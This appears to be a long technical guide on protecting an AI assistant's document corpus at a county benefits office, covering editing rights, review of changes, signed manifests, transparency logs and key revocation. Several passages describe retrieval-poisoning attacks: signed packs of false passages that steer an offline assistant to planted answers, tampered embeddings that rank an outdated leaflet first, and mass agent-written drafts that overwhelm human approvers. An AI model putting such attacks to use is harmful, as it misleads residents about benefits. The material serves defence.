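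Every page in the top tier needs a named owner and a deputy. Listing a team as the owner, such as "the benefits team", is not enough, because each member can assume that another is watching the page. The owner decides who may edit the page, sets a date to check that it is still correct, and handles reports of errors.

Editing rights should also expire unless somebody renews them. People keep old permissions when they change jobs, and service accounts keep working after their projects finish. The office could set rights to expire after six or twelve months and remove them immediately when somebody changes roles. Microsoft offers SharePoint administrators tools for reviewing access and finding stale content, but a person still has to decide whether each permission is needed.

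The office should plan an exception for emergencies. If a new limit takes effect tomorrow and the approver is ill, one authorised person should be able to publish the change alone. The system would record the reason and alert the owner, and a second person would check the page on the next working day. If nobody checks it, the matter should go to a manager. The system should not automatically restore the previous version, because in this case that version would contain the old limit.

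The right to retire a page should also be granted separately. Removing an accurate page can do as much damage as editing it, because the assistant may then rely on an old leaflet. Many staff should be able to report a page as dangerous, but only a few should be able to remove it.

### How existing systems grant the right to publish

All of this applies outside AI too. ISO 9001, a quality-management standard that many kinds of organisations follow, has long required control over documents. ISO (2026), the international standards body, launched a new edition in September, which ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes as mainly keeping the 2015 version's framework and basic requirements.

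According to ISMS.online's summary of the 2015 text, an organisation's relevant authorities review and approve documents for suitability. isoTracker's *Document Control in ISO 9001:2015* adds that nobody may make unauthorised or unrecorded changes to the required content, and that each organisation chooses its own method according to its size and complexity. The county could comply with elaborate software or something much simpler.

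The standard also requires documents to be available and suitable for use where and when people need them, according to Auditor Training Online's *Explaining ISO 9001 Clause 7.5.3 Control of Documented Information*. An office that protects its income page so tightly that nobody updates it in October would satisfy the rule about unauthorised changes but break this one. In its guidance on the 2015 edition, ISO (2019) stresses that organisations can decide how much documentation they need.

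Medical-device makers follow a more specific standard, ISO 13485, which has been part of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules since February 2026. It requires changes to be approved by the function that approved the original document, or by another designated function with access to the relevant background. For the county, that would mean sending a new income limit to the eligibility unit, because a web editor might not know whether the figure is right.

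Support desks often use a more open method, Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), in which the people who answer questions also write and correct the articles. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?* announced that the method is now called Knowledge-Centered Success and that its "licensing model" is now its "proficiency model." The principle is that people earn wider rights by showing good judgement.

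The Consortium for Service Innovation's *KCS Roles and the Licensing Model* sets out three levels. A Candidate writes articles that a more experienced colleague reviews or finishes. A Contributor can validate articles without a coach's review and can edit internal ones. A Publisher can make articles visible outside the organisation and edit them afterwards. Contributors and Publishers should pass an exam and renew their rights regularly, and can lose them through poor judgement. Some organisations require renewal every year, while others grant the rights for life.

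Universities have turned these levels into rules. The University of Alaska's *KCS Management Level Progression* requires Contributors to score at least 85% on article quality and several other measures, complete training and obtain a coach's recommendation. At the University of Maryland, new student workers on the service desk can publish only articles marked "Not Validated." An assistant would have to take account of that marking, because if it gives a student's unvalidated note the same weight as an approved policy, people who read its answer won't know that the information was unvalidated.

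Even Publishers typically can't delete or archive a public article themselves, because the Consortium considers the consequences of removal hard to assess. That supports keeping the right to remove a page separate from the right to edit it.

KCS is built to encourage open editing, but it restricts changes to pages like the one that states the county's income limit. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *KCS Article State* separates "experience based" articles, which a large community can improve, from "compliance based" ones, which contain policy, regulatory or legal information. Only designated people can create or change a compliance article, though everyone should be able to comment on it or report a problem.

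The label that separates the two kinds of article also controls who can edit them, because anyone who can remove the compliance label can open the page to general editing. ServiceNow's *Managing KCS article states* explains that only four roles in the company's software can change an article's confidence rating. An office should restrict the compliance label at least as tightly.

Wikipedia's pending changes system separates editing from publishing in a different way. The Signpost (2010), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, described the system after a two-month trial. People can edit a protected article as usual, but readers see the most recent version that a trusted user has edited or confirmed. An organisation can do the same for an assistant by having it read only the accepted version, so that pending edits don't affect its answers.

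Wikipedia's pending changes page describes the check as a quick look for obviously inappropriate content, such as vandalism, copyright violations and breaches of the policy on living people. A neatly made change from $1,500 to $1,300 is none of these. Trusted users' own edits also go live without a second person's review, so an attacker would need only one stolen account to publish a change. The county could also hold edits for review, but it would need a stricter check for eligibility pages and a rule against approving one's own edits.

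### Tight control and open editing

The security argument for restricting write access is that anyone who can change a document might make a mistake, lose a password or act dishonestly. The ConfusedPilot researchers recommend limiting who can upload or modify the documents an assistant uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning*. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, went further, telling The Stack that these systems work better with a closed repository to which internal users can't freely add instructions.

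Restricting who can edit a page can delay updates, and outdated pages lead to wrong answers too. Security advice often leaves this out. The Consortium for Service Innovation estimates that many organisations without KCS take 60 to 90 days or more to identify, document and release a new article, and that the value of support knowledge begins to fall 30 days after someone first discovers the problem. If a change to the county's income limit took 60 days to reach the page, the assistant would answer about 1,200 questions from the old figure, as many as a false edit would affect if it lasted 60 days.

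The figures for those delays come from the Consortium for Service Innovation, which promotes KCS as the remedy. They also concern technical support, where the case for open editing is unusually strong. KCS relies on the idea that "reuse is review." A support worker who tries a published fix soon learns whether it works and can correct the article immediately. The Consortium therefore considers routine review of every unvalidated article a waste of effort.

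Whether open editing is safe depends heavily on how quickly the people who use a page would discover that it was wrong. They would notice faulty instructions for resetting a password within minutes, but they might never notice a wrong eligibility figure. A caseworker can repeat an incorrect income limit of $1,300 a hundred times without seeing anything fail, and that reuse would make the error look more trustworthy.

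Opponents of checking before publication also worry that it discourages contributors and burdens reviewers. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* tested those concerns on 17 large Wikipedia editions that had used the system behind pending changes. The system was very effective at hiding low-quality edits from readers. It had at most moderate effects on the amount and quality of contributions, though some evidence suggested that it discouraged people without accounts. Paid staff with accounts are a different population, but the result weakens the argument that requiring approval must severely reduce contributions.

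Waiting times need not be long either. According to Wikipedia's help page on pending changes, edits rarely waited more than a day or two as of February 2025, and the queue was often empty. Wikipedia had many volunteers doing a quick check, whereas the county would have few approvers doing a slower one. The county should therefore measure how long eligibility changes wait and appoint more approvers if the queue grows. The Consortium applies a similar test in simple environments, where it treats an article waiting for publication as a sign of too few Publishers.

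The county could sensibly let all 600 staff propose corrections to the income page but only a few people publish them. Staff could then act on errors they notice without being able to introduce new ones. Many of the most important changes are announced in advance. The new SNAP limits, for example, took effect nearly six weeks after the date on USDA's signed memorandum, which left time to draft, check and approve a new page.

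## Reviewing a change before it is published

A monthly income limit of $1,300 looks as plausible as one of $1,500, so a reviewer who reads only the edited page has no reason to object. In a useful review, the reviewer sees what changed and then checks a document outside the page to find out which figure is right.

### From draft to approval

The editor submits a draft with the reason for the change and the exact place in the original source that supports it, such as a table in the memorandum that set the limit. A reason such as "Updated per new guidance" is too vague, because the reviewer would have to guess which guidance the editor meant.

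Software then compares the draft with the published version. If it compared the draft with the editor's previous one instead, an editor could change the limit in one draft and a comma in the next, and the reviewer would see only the comma. The comparison should also use the text that the indexing program will extract from the file, because a page can contain white text on a white background, which a person won't see but the assistant will read.

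Next, the software lists every changed number, name, date and negation separately. If an editor rewrites four paragraphs and changes one digit, the digit is easy to miss among all the highlighted text in the comparison. Negations include "unless" and "except" as well as "not." The list should also include changes to headings and to words like "must" and "may." Changing a table's heading from "household of one" to "household of two" changes the meaning of every figure in the table.

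Simple rules are good at finding changed numbers. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery. A rule that compared numbers and units in the English text and the translation caught all 1,477 planted changes to numbers and units, but missed nearly all the altered words. It also raised false alarms on 38% of harmless changes to how a number or unit was written, including every changed thousands separator. A small language model trained on planted errors in words, numbers and units caught 98% of removed negations and 96% of weakened obligations, but only 85% of changed numbers and 62% of changed units. An office would therefore do well to use both a rule and a model. The county would be comparing two versions of a page in the same language, which should be easier than comparing translations, so it might see fewer false alarms.

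The reviewer then checks each item on the list against the source. They should get the memorandum from its publisher or the office's own records, because a dishonest editor could attach an altered copy. Reading the source before looking at the draft's figure also helps. When the reviewer finds $1,500 in the memorandum and types it in, the software reports that the draft has $1,300.

When the approver accepts a draft, the system records the approver's name and the hash of that draft. Before publishing, a program computes the file's hash again and stops if the hashes differ. For example, if someone changes $1,500 to $1,300 after the approver accepts the page, publication fails.

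An approval should work only once and expire soon, or somebody could reuse last year's approval to republish last year's limit. The system should also record the hash of the version that the draft will replace. If another edit goes live while the draft is waiting, the reviewer needs to compare the draft with the new version. None of this helps if the approver accepts $1,300 by mistake, because the hash will then match the false page.

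### How often people catch planted errors

Reviewers who read a whole document with nothing to compare it to miss most of its errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, and sent them three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine errors, or 29% to 33%. Training made little difference, and Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

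Those rates are probably too pessimistic for an edit to an existing page, because the software shows the reviewer which text changed. They apply better to a new page, because there is no published version to compare it with.

People also do poorly when they can't look anything up. In *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016), people recruited online saw pairs of Wikipedia articles and had to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right in 66% of 3,200 judgements, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes were usually longer. A program that also used the author's editing history and mentions in other articles scored 86%, but it scored 47% when restricted to the articles' appearance. The hoaxes were entirely invented articles, which give a reader more to be suspicious of than one changed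 figure on a genuine official page.

In 2007 the philosopher P.D. Magnus tested something closer to a small edit by inserting 36 false sentences into Wikipedia articles, mostly about philosophers. Within two days editors had removed 15 and flagged three, according to the raw data in *Fibs in Wikipedia*, but nobody had dealt with the other half. Several of the removals happened when one editor undid three of his changes in a row, presumably out of distrust for the author rather than after checking each sentence. Magnus later repeated the test and reported "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023).

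Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reported a better result from an earlier test, in which volunteers removed all of professor Alexander Halavais's planted errors within three hours. In all these Wikipedia tests, though, nobody was assigned to check a particular edit, as a county reviewer would be.

The closest comparison to an altered official page comes from lending. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested three experienced loan reviewers on bank statements, tax forms and payslips in which software had replaced the applicant's identity. The reviewers didn't know about the changes and couldn't see the originals. They cited a real alteration in 14 of their 132 judgements.

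Reviewers noticed a real alteration in 9 of 23 files that contradicted themselves, 5 of 78 that contradicted only another file, and none of the 31 with no contradiction. In all 14 cases, they cited account or taxpayer numbers that disagreed. Three reviewers are far too few to give a general rate, and the research came from a fraud-detection company. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have caught the last 31 without contacting the bank or employer. A neatly changed income limit would be just as hard to catch if no other page gives the figure.

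### A second reader or the source

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check dangerous medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before seeing the first nurse's result. Similarly, a document reviewer can read the memorandum behind a change before seeing the proposed edit.

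There is little evidence on whether double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to lower error rates than single checks. Many of the studies in that review hadn't established whether the checks were independent. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that one Australian hospital compared the two methods and recorded four errors with single checks and five with double checks, which is too few to show which method is better.

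In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy, 60% a name that didn't match the patient's wristband, and 63% an expired drug. The median participant completed one of the seven steps in the double-check. As in a document review, anyone who compared two records could have found these errors, so 60% is a reasonable catch rate for a worked example.

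If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, each misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both.

Now suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to anyone who doesn't open the source, and neither reviewer opens it. To catch 60% of all errors, each must catch 60 of every 70 visible ones, or about 86%, and miss the other 14%. The share that gets past both is then:

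0.30 + 0.70 × (1 − 0.60 / 0.70)² ≈ 0.31

Adding the second reviewer reduces the share of errors that pass from 40% to 31%, a much smaller reduction than in the first calculation. The table extends the example to three reviewers, and its last column shows the result if every reviewer opens the source. That column assumes that opening the source makes a hidden error as easy to catch as a visible one.

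| Reviewers | No hidden errors | 30% hidden, nobody opens the source | 30% hidden, everybody opens the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40% pass | 40% pass | 14% pass |
| Two | 16% pass | 31% pass | 2% pass |
| Three | 6% pass | 30% pass | 0.3% pass |

One reviewer who opens the source lets through less than half as many errors as two who don't. Adding more readers who don't open it can't bring the figure in the third column below 30%, because that share of errors can't be detected without the source. The inputs are invented, but an office could estimate its own catch rate with seeded edits, which are false changes planted under supervision. On eligibility pages, the share of hidden errors may well be higher than 30%, because a wrong limit usually looks like an ordinary number. The office should therefore make sure its first reviewer opens the source before it pays for a second one.

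### What language models catch

A language model can read every draft, but like a person, it has difficulty checking one without the source. In published tests, language models also had uneven results on errors that were visible in the text.

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase in each of a set of academic papers. Gemini 3.0 Pro found 3 of 6 errors when given one paper at a time, and 18 of 30 in two small batches. In six larger batches, it found 4 of 144 and reported phrases that weren't in any of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel." Across the single papers and small batches, it found half of the reversed claims.

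Parekh and colleagues describe this as a collapse that comes with larger batches, but one of the small batches had seven papers and the large ones had eight, so size alone is unlikely to explain it. The model had to fetch each paper from a link, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed without reporting it. An office can avoid that problem by putting the text in the prompt, one page at a time. Software should also confirm that any passage the model objects to appears in the draft.

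Parekh and colleagues cite two larger tests from 2025. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, by Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, by Son, Hong and colleagues, tested models on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction. No model found more than 21.1% of those errors, and at most 6.1% of a model's reports were correct. Newer models will probably do better on both tests, but they still can't determine the county's limit unless somebody gives them the memorandum.

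Asking a model for an overall score is a poor way to find errors. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test in which model graders gave marks out of 100 to seven copies of a project, each with one planted error. Only the copy with fabricated data lost many marks. The other errors included a headline that misstated the main finding. The graders may have noticed some of these errors and considered them minor, but an approver who saw only the score wouldn't know about them.

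A model given an incomplete record of changes can miss outdated rules that it would catch without the record. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. With a correct record of replacements, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then removed the entries for 24 of those citations. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 from the texts alone, but only one when it also had the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also returned. In the county, a log of policy changes with one entry missing could lead a model to accept an old limit, so the model should get the memorandum itself.

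The model could extract the limit from the memorandum and from the draft, and ordinary software could then compare the two figures and send any mismatch to the reviewer. The reviewer should still do their own check when the figures match, and it may be better not to display a match. Oksanen warns that reviewers could come to trust a "same meaning" label and skim the text it covers.

### When AI agents write the drafts

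AI agents can produce drafts much faster than people can check them. Suppose each of the 40 caseworkers who can instruct the county's writing agent uses it to submit five eligibility changes a week. The approver now receives 200 drafts a week instead of 20, which take 50 hours to check instead of five. An approver who still has only five hours can spend 90 seconds on each, enough to glance at the comparison but not to open the source. Most of the drafts will be fine, so the approver will rarely see any harm from clicking "approve."

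*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines systems where companies exchange trade data under machine-readable rules that an agent drafts and a person approves. Even without permission to publish, the agent can still influence what the person publishes. Lee and Lee argue that as drafts multiply, approval "degrades toward ratification." Anyone who can manipulate the agent's drafts then has much the same power as someone who can publish, while the log records that a person approved every change.

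In their proposed approval stage, the approver sees each draft compared with the published rules. A program flags any change that loosens the rules and sends it to two approvers. A first publication always goes to two approvers because there is nothing to compare it with. Each approver may act on only a limited number of flagged drafts in a given period, and the rest wait in a queue whose length everyone can see. Quotas stop any one participant from flooding that queue. As in the procedure above, each approval can be used only once, expires soon and is valid only for the draft whose hash was recorded.

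The limit on approvals replaces hurried approvals with a visible backlog, which a manager can do something about, but it doesn't make anyone read more carefully. If the county limited each approver to 20 eligibility drafts a week, 200 drafts a week would require ten approvers, and with fewer the queue would keep growing. Lee and Lee found the same pattern in a simulation. At the lowest rate of drafting, three approvers could keep up with 200 participants, but with 500 participants the queue grew without limit.

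They also tested which changes their program would flag, using 90 edits to a sample agreement. Six of the edits only relabelled a field of data as less sensitive, but all six changed what the agreement allowed. A program that read only the text of the rules missed every one. The county's tier setting is a similar weak point, so any change to it should get the fullest review.

The exact wording of the flagging conditions also mattered. A narrow reading of the conditions missed 33 of the 69 edits to the rules' text that had an effect, mostly because it covered deleted prohibitions and duties but not weakened ones. A broad reading missed none, but it also flagged 15 edits that had no effect. An office should accept such extra flags on its eligibility pages, where somebody could weaken a condition without deleting it.

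The case for the approval stage as a whole still rests on reasoning about its design, not on test results. No human approvers took part in these experiments, and Lee and Lee measured only whether a dangerous edit would reach a reviewer, not whether the reviewer would stop it. They mention that the best-known attempt to measure this in software used reviewers who hadn't consented, and that its authors withdrew it.

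### Delay and lighter review

Review holds up correct changes along with false ones, and the county can estimate what that costs. A false limit that stayed on the page for 60 days would affect 1,200 answers. If one edit in a thousand is wrong, and a reviewer who opens the source catches 86% of the wrong ones, the average review prevents about one false answer:

0.001 × 0.86 × 1,200 ≈ 1.03

If a draft corrects a figure that is already wrong, delaying it by about an hour and a quarter causes as many false answers as the review is expected to prevent. The 15 minutes of checking is therefore easy to justify, but leaving the draft in a queue for a day is not. This calculation covers only honest mistakes. Nobody knows how often an attacker will try to change the page, and an office that takes the threat seriously could reasonably accept a longer wait.

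Much of the delay is avoidable. When an agency announces a new limit in advance, the office can schedule the approved page to appear on the day the limit takes effect. It can also review urgent corrections first and have a reviewer on call during working hours.

A lighter review makes sense when an error would do little harm, somebody would notice it quickly, and an editor could easily reverse it. Even on some important pages, one person can probably approve a draft from the comparison alone if software finds that it changes no numbers, names, dates, headings, negations or obligations. Software should decide whether an edit qualifies, because an editor could describe a change to a limit as a spelling correction. When the same new figure goes onto 50 pages, a reviewer can check it against the source once and let software confirm that all 50 pages match.

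For less important pages, the office can publish first and check afterwards, as long as it checks soon. Kumar and colleagues found that, of the Wikipedia hoaxes editors eventually caught, 92% were flagged within a day of the first check on the new article. A hoax that survived that day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month.

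## Recording origin and signing approved versions

Review protects the income page only if the assistant reads the text the approver accepted. The county's three synchronisation administrators and five engineers can change that text afterwards without opening the editing screen. A signed record of each approved version lets a program detect such a change, as long as none of those eight people can use the approvers' signing keys.

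### From an approved page to a signed manifest

The office first has to set the exact form of the file, because a hash depends on every byte and two files that look identical can differ. A PDF may record the time somebody last saved it, and software can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Without a fixed form, harmless differences would cause false alarms, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) sets out such rules for VectorPin, a system for signing embeddings in which one extra line break makes a signature fail. Accented characters take one standard form, fields appear in a fixed order with no spaces between them, and a program omits an empty field instead of writing "null."

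A program then computes the hash, usually with SHA-256, which produces 64 characters for a file of any length. The county should hash both the original file and the text that its indexing program extracts from it, since the assistant reads only the extracted text.

The hashes go into a manifest, which lists every approved document with its version and hash. The manifest is also a good place for provenance, the record of where a document came from, who changed it and who approved it. The entry for the income page might contain these fields:

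| Field | Entry for the income page | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Document and version | Income limits, version 12 | Distinguishes this page from earlier ones |
| Hashes | One of the file, one of the extracted text | Reveal a later change to either |
| Source | The memorandum that set the limit, with its hash | Lets anyone reopen the exact source |
| Author and approver | Two named people | Shows who answers for the figure |
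| Effective date | October 1 | Stops a page approved in August from going live early |
| Review date | The following September | Prompts the owner to look for a new limit |

For documents that change often, one approver's name may not be enough. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and allied agencies, recommends signing the original and having each person who later changes it sign their revision.

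Signing one manifest that covers all 4,000 documents makes a missing document obvious. It also stops an intruder from combining versions that were never current together, such as this year's income limit with last year's definition of income. The Update Framework's *Security*, which lists known attacks on software updates, calls this a mix-and-match attack. If the office signed each document separately instead, an intruder could delete one or bring back last year's copy, and all the remaining signatures would still be valid.

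Before using a page, a program checks the manifest's signature with a public key it already holds. It then hashes the page and compares the result with the manifest. The public key has to reach the program by a separate route, or an intruder could replace it along with the page and the manifest. Someone other than the synchronisation administrators should run the checking program, because those administrators could otherwise switch it off.

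### Dividing the power to sign

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for protecting software updates, and its designers assumed that somebody would eventually steal a signing key. They therefore divided signing among four roles. The same division would work for documents:

| TUF role | What it signs | Who might hold the keys in the county |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Senior managers, on devices kept offline |
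| Targets | The hashes of approved files | Approvers |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every list of files | The records manager |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest | An automatic program |

The timestamp key has to stay on a connected computer, where it is easier to steal, but a thief could do little damage with it because it can't approve a file. The targets role can also delegate part of its power. The county could make the eligibility unit's keys valid only for the eligibility folder and the facilities team's keys valid only for parking, so a thief with a parking key couldn't sign a new income limit.

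Each role also sets a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a system in which one key can add new text, but replacing or deleting existing text requires signatures from several editors. Those changes are riskier because they also remove the true text. This distinction makes sense for most of a corpus, but on eligibility pages the county should require two signatures for additions as well, because a single added text misled assistants most of the time in several poisoning experiments.

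With a threshold of two, a thief needs two keys. Suppose that six editors hold keys, and that each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year, as in the earlier example. The chance that thieves steal at least one is 5.9%. The chance that they steal at least two is:

1 − 0.99⁶ − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.0015

That is 0.15%, about one-fortieth as high. The true reduction would be smaller, because real thefts aren't independent. Keeping each key on a separate physical device would help. A threshold of two also lets the office publish when four of the six editors are away, whereas a threshold of six would stop all updates whenever one was ill.

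### Version numbers and expiry dates

Last year's manifest still has a valid signature, so an attacker could put it back along with last year's income page. To prevent this, every manifest has a version number and an expiry date, and the checking program remembers the highest version it has accepted. It accepts a new manifest only if:

new version > stored version, and today's date < expiry date

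If the county is on version 208 and somebody presents version 190, the program rejects it even though its signature is valid. To restore old text, the office signs it again under a new number.

An attacker can also stop new versions from arriving. If the checking program never receives version 208, it keeps using version 207, which still passes the version rule. The Update Framework detects this with the timestamp, which an automatic program re-signs at short intervals. If the timestamp expires and no new one arrives, the checking program reports that something may be blocking updates.

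This regular signing is unpopular with some engineers. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from a software-signing project, calls it "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and describes the threat as fairly narrow. The threat matters more in a benefits office, where last year's page was once correct but is now wrong. The county still has to choose an interval. A timestamp that lasts four days would stay valid through a long weekend if the signing program failed, but an attacker could block an update for up to four days before the alarm went off, affecting about 80 answers about the income limit.

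A thief with the right keys could exploit version numbers by signing version 1,000,000, which would make the genuine version 209 look old. TUF handles this by replacing the timestamp and snapshot keys, which causes the checking program to delete its stored records for those roles and start again. The office should also be careful when it restores a server from a backup, because the restored program may have an old version number stored and accept a manifest it would otherwise have rejected.

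### Logs that expose a rewritten history

A manifest describes the documents as they are now. Someone with enough keys could sign a false income page, leave it up for a month, sign a correct one and then delete every trace of the false version. A transparency log makes that deletion detectable by keeping a permanent record of each manifest or change.

In a simple log, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash:

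hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If somebody alters entry 500, its hash and every later hash change. In a year's log of 10,400 edits, the forger would have to recompute 9,900 later hashes, which takes a computer almost no time. The chain therefore protects the history only if somebody else has a copy of a recent hash. The county could send the latest hash to its auditor every evening. The auditor wouldn't need to read or store any documents, because a rewritten log would no longer match the hash from the evening before.

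Certificate Transparency uses public logs of this kind for certificates, the signed files that help browsers confirm they have reached the right website. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs arrange hashes in a tree, which makes checking quick. In a log of 10,400 entries, a program needs at most 14 other hashes to confirm that the log includes a particular entry, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,400. The program can also quickly check whether today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

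The county could publish its log, since its eligibility rules are already public. An office with confidential documents could keep an internal log and give only the hashes to an outsider. In either case, a dishonest log operator might show one history to the auditor and another to the assistant, so the auditor and the checking program should compare their latest hashes.

A log doesn't stop anyone from adding a false entry, and it's of little use if nobody reads it. The named owner of the income page should get a message whenever a new version appears in the log, much as a website's owner watches for new certificates.

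### Revoking a stolen key

If a thief takes an approver's laptop and can use the signing key on it, changing the approver's password won't stop the thief from signing files elsewhere. Every program that checks signatures has to start rejecting that key.

When a key is stolen under The Update Framework, the holders of the root keys sign a new list of trusted keys that leaves it out. If the key belonged to a unit with delegated power, whoever delegated that power replaces the key instead. A program that has been offline for months works through each intermediate version of the root list in order. Each version must be signed by enough of the previous version's root keys and enough of its own. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, version 2 must have at least two signatures from version 1's keys and three from its own. A thief with only one of the old root keys can't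 meet either requirement.

If thieves get enough root keys to meet the threshold, they can sign their own list. The office then has to deliver new keys by a separate route, and the TUF specification warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible. That is a strong reason to keep root keys offline and in different places.

Revoking a stolen key stops future signatures but doesn't show which earlier ones the thief made. A thief can put a false date on a signature, but can't insert it into last month's log if an outsider has last month's hash. The office can therefore use the log to list everything the key signed after the theft. If the key could sign any of the 20 eligibility edits made each week, and the theft went unnoticed for ten days, staff would have about 29 edits to check against their sources.

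Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards and is urging organisations to adopt them faster. Common signature schemes such as Ed25519 are not among those standards, so an office buying signing software now should check that it supports the post-quantum standards and can replace one signature scheme with another.

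### Eleven update packages on a Raspberry Pi

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested many of these checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. The device ran an offline assistant that received new documents in "knowledge packs," each containing passages, their embeddings and a signed manifest of hashes. Publishers prepare the embeddings in advance because the device took 28.8 minutes to embed 950 passages. Checking a pack's signature and hashes took only about 4.4 milliseconds.

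The researchers tested two checking programs on eleven packs. The basic one required matching hashes and a signature from any key in the device's store. The layered one also checked the version number, expiry date and embedding model, and whether the publisher had revoked the key.

| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
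| Current pack issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Same, but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
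| Validly signed pack of false passages | Accepted | Accepted |

The basic program accepted six of the nine attacks that broke a rule about packs. The layered program rejected all nine and took only 0.02 milliseconds longer, so there is little reason to check only signatures and hashes.

The test includes the pack that named the current key because the researchers' own code had a flaw. The device stored both the current key and the revoked one. The first version of the layered program accepted a signature from either, then checked whether the publisher had revoked the key *named in the manifest*. Someone with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key, and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, made the program use the named key for both checks, and repeated all the tests. Any office that writes its own checking program should test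 this case, since an ordinary test with a revoked key would not have revealed the problem.

These tests covered particular invalid packs and don't show that the device would resist a determined attacker. For example, the researchers assumed that nobody could reset the stored version number, and expiry checks depended on the device's clock. Both researchers work for a company that develops commercial software in this area. In later work, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added a transparency log and the rule about several editors' signatures, and the checks rejected all 12 attacks on the update process.

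### An authorised person can sign a falsehood

The last pack in the table would have been the most dangerous. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly and wrote five false passages for each. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the new pack with the publisher's current key. Both programs correctly accepted it, because everything they could check was in order.

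Afterwards the assistant answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. Additional checks required the retrieved passages to resemble the question and tested whether they supported the answer. Still, 13 of the 14 planted answers passed, because the false passages repeated the questions and stated the false answers plainly. The test used one small model and a large number of false passages, but a signature would be just as valid on a pack with one false passage.

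The same problem arises if a county approver, by mistake or on purpose, signs a page that wrongly gives the limit as $1,300. A second signature, like a second reviewer, helps only if the second signer opens the memorandum. Signatures do show who approved the page, which may deter a dishonest employee and will make an investigation easier. But to find a false number on a signed page, someone has to check the page against its source.

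### A valid signature on the wrong embedding

Signing an index covers both its text and its embeddings, but it doesn't show that each embedding came from the text beside it. Before the index is signed, a dishonest engineer could give an outdated leaflet an embedding very close to that of the resident's question, without changing the leaflet's text. The assistant would then retrieve the leaflet ahead of the income page. The signature would be valid, and a reviewer who read the text would find nothing wrong.

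The obvious remedy is to recompute each embedding from its text and compare it with the stored one. They won't always match exactly, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different processors or when it handles several texts at once. A checking program may therefore accept small differences. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much an attacker could change an embedding and still pass such a check.

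Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings, and a similarity of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of 2.56 degrees. A program that accepts anything above 0.999 therefore lets an attacker turn an embedding by up to 2.56 degrees. What matters is how that compares with the margin:

margin = (angle from question to nearest rival) − (angle from question to right chunk)

An attacker can move a rival chunk ahead of the right one if the margin between them is smaller than the permitted turn. Suppose the right chunk is 40.0 degrees from the question and its nearest rival is 41.5 degrees away, a margin of 1.5 degrees. A tolerance of 0.999 lets the attacker turn the rival by 2.56 degrees, to 38.94 degrees, which puts it ahead of the right chunk. A tolerance of 0.9999 permits a turn of only 0.81 degrees, which leaves the rival behind at 40.69 degrees.

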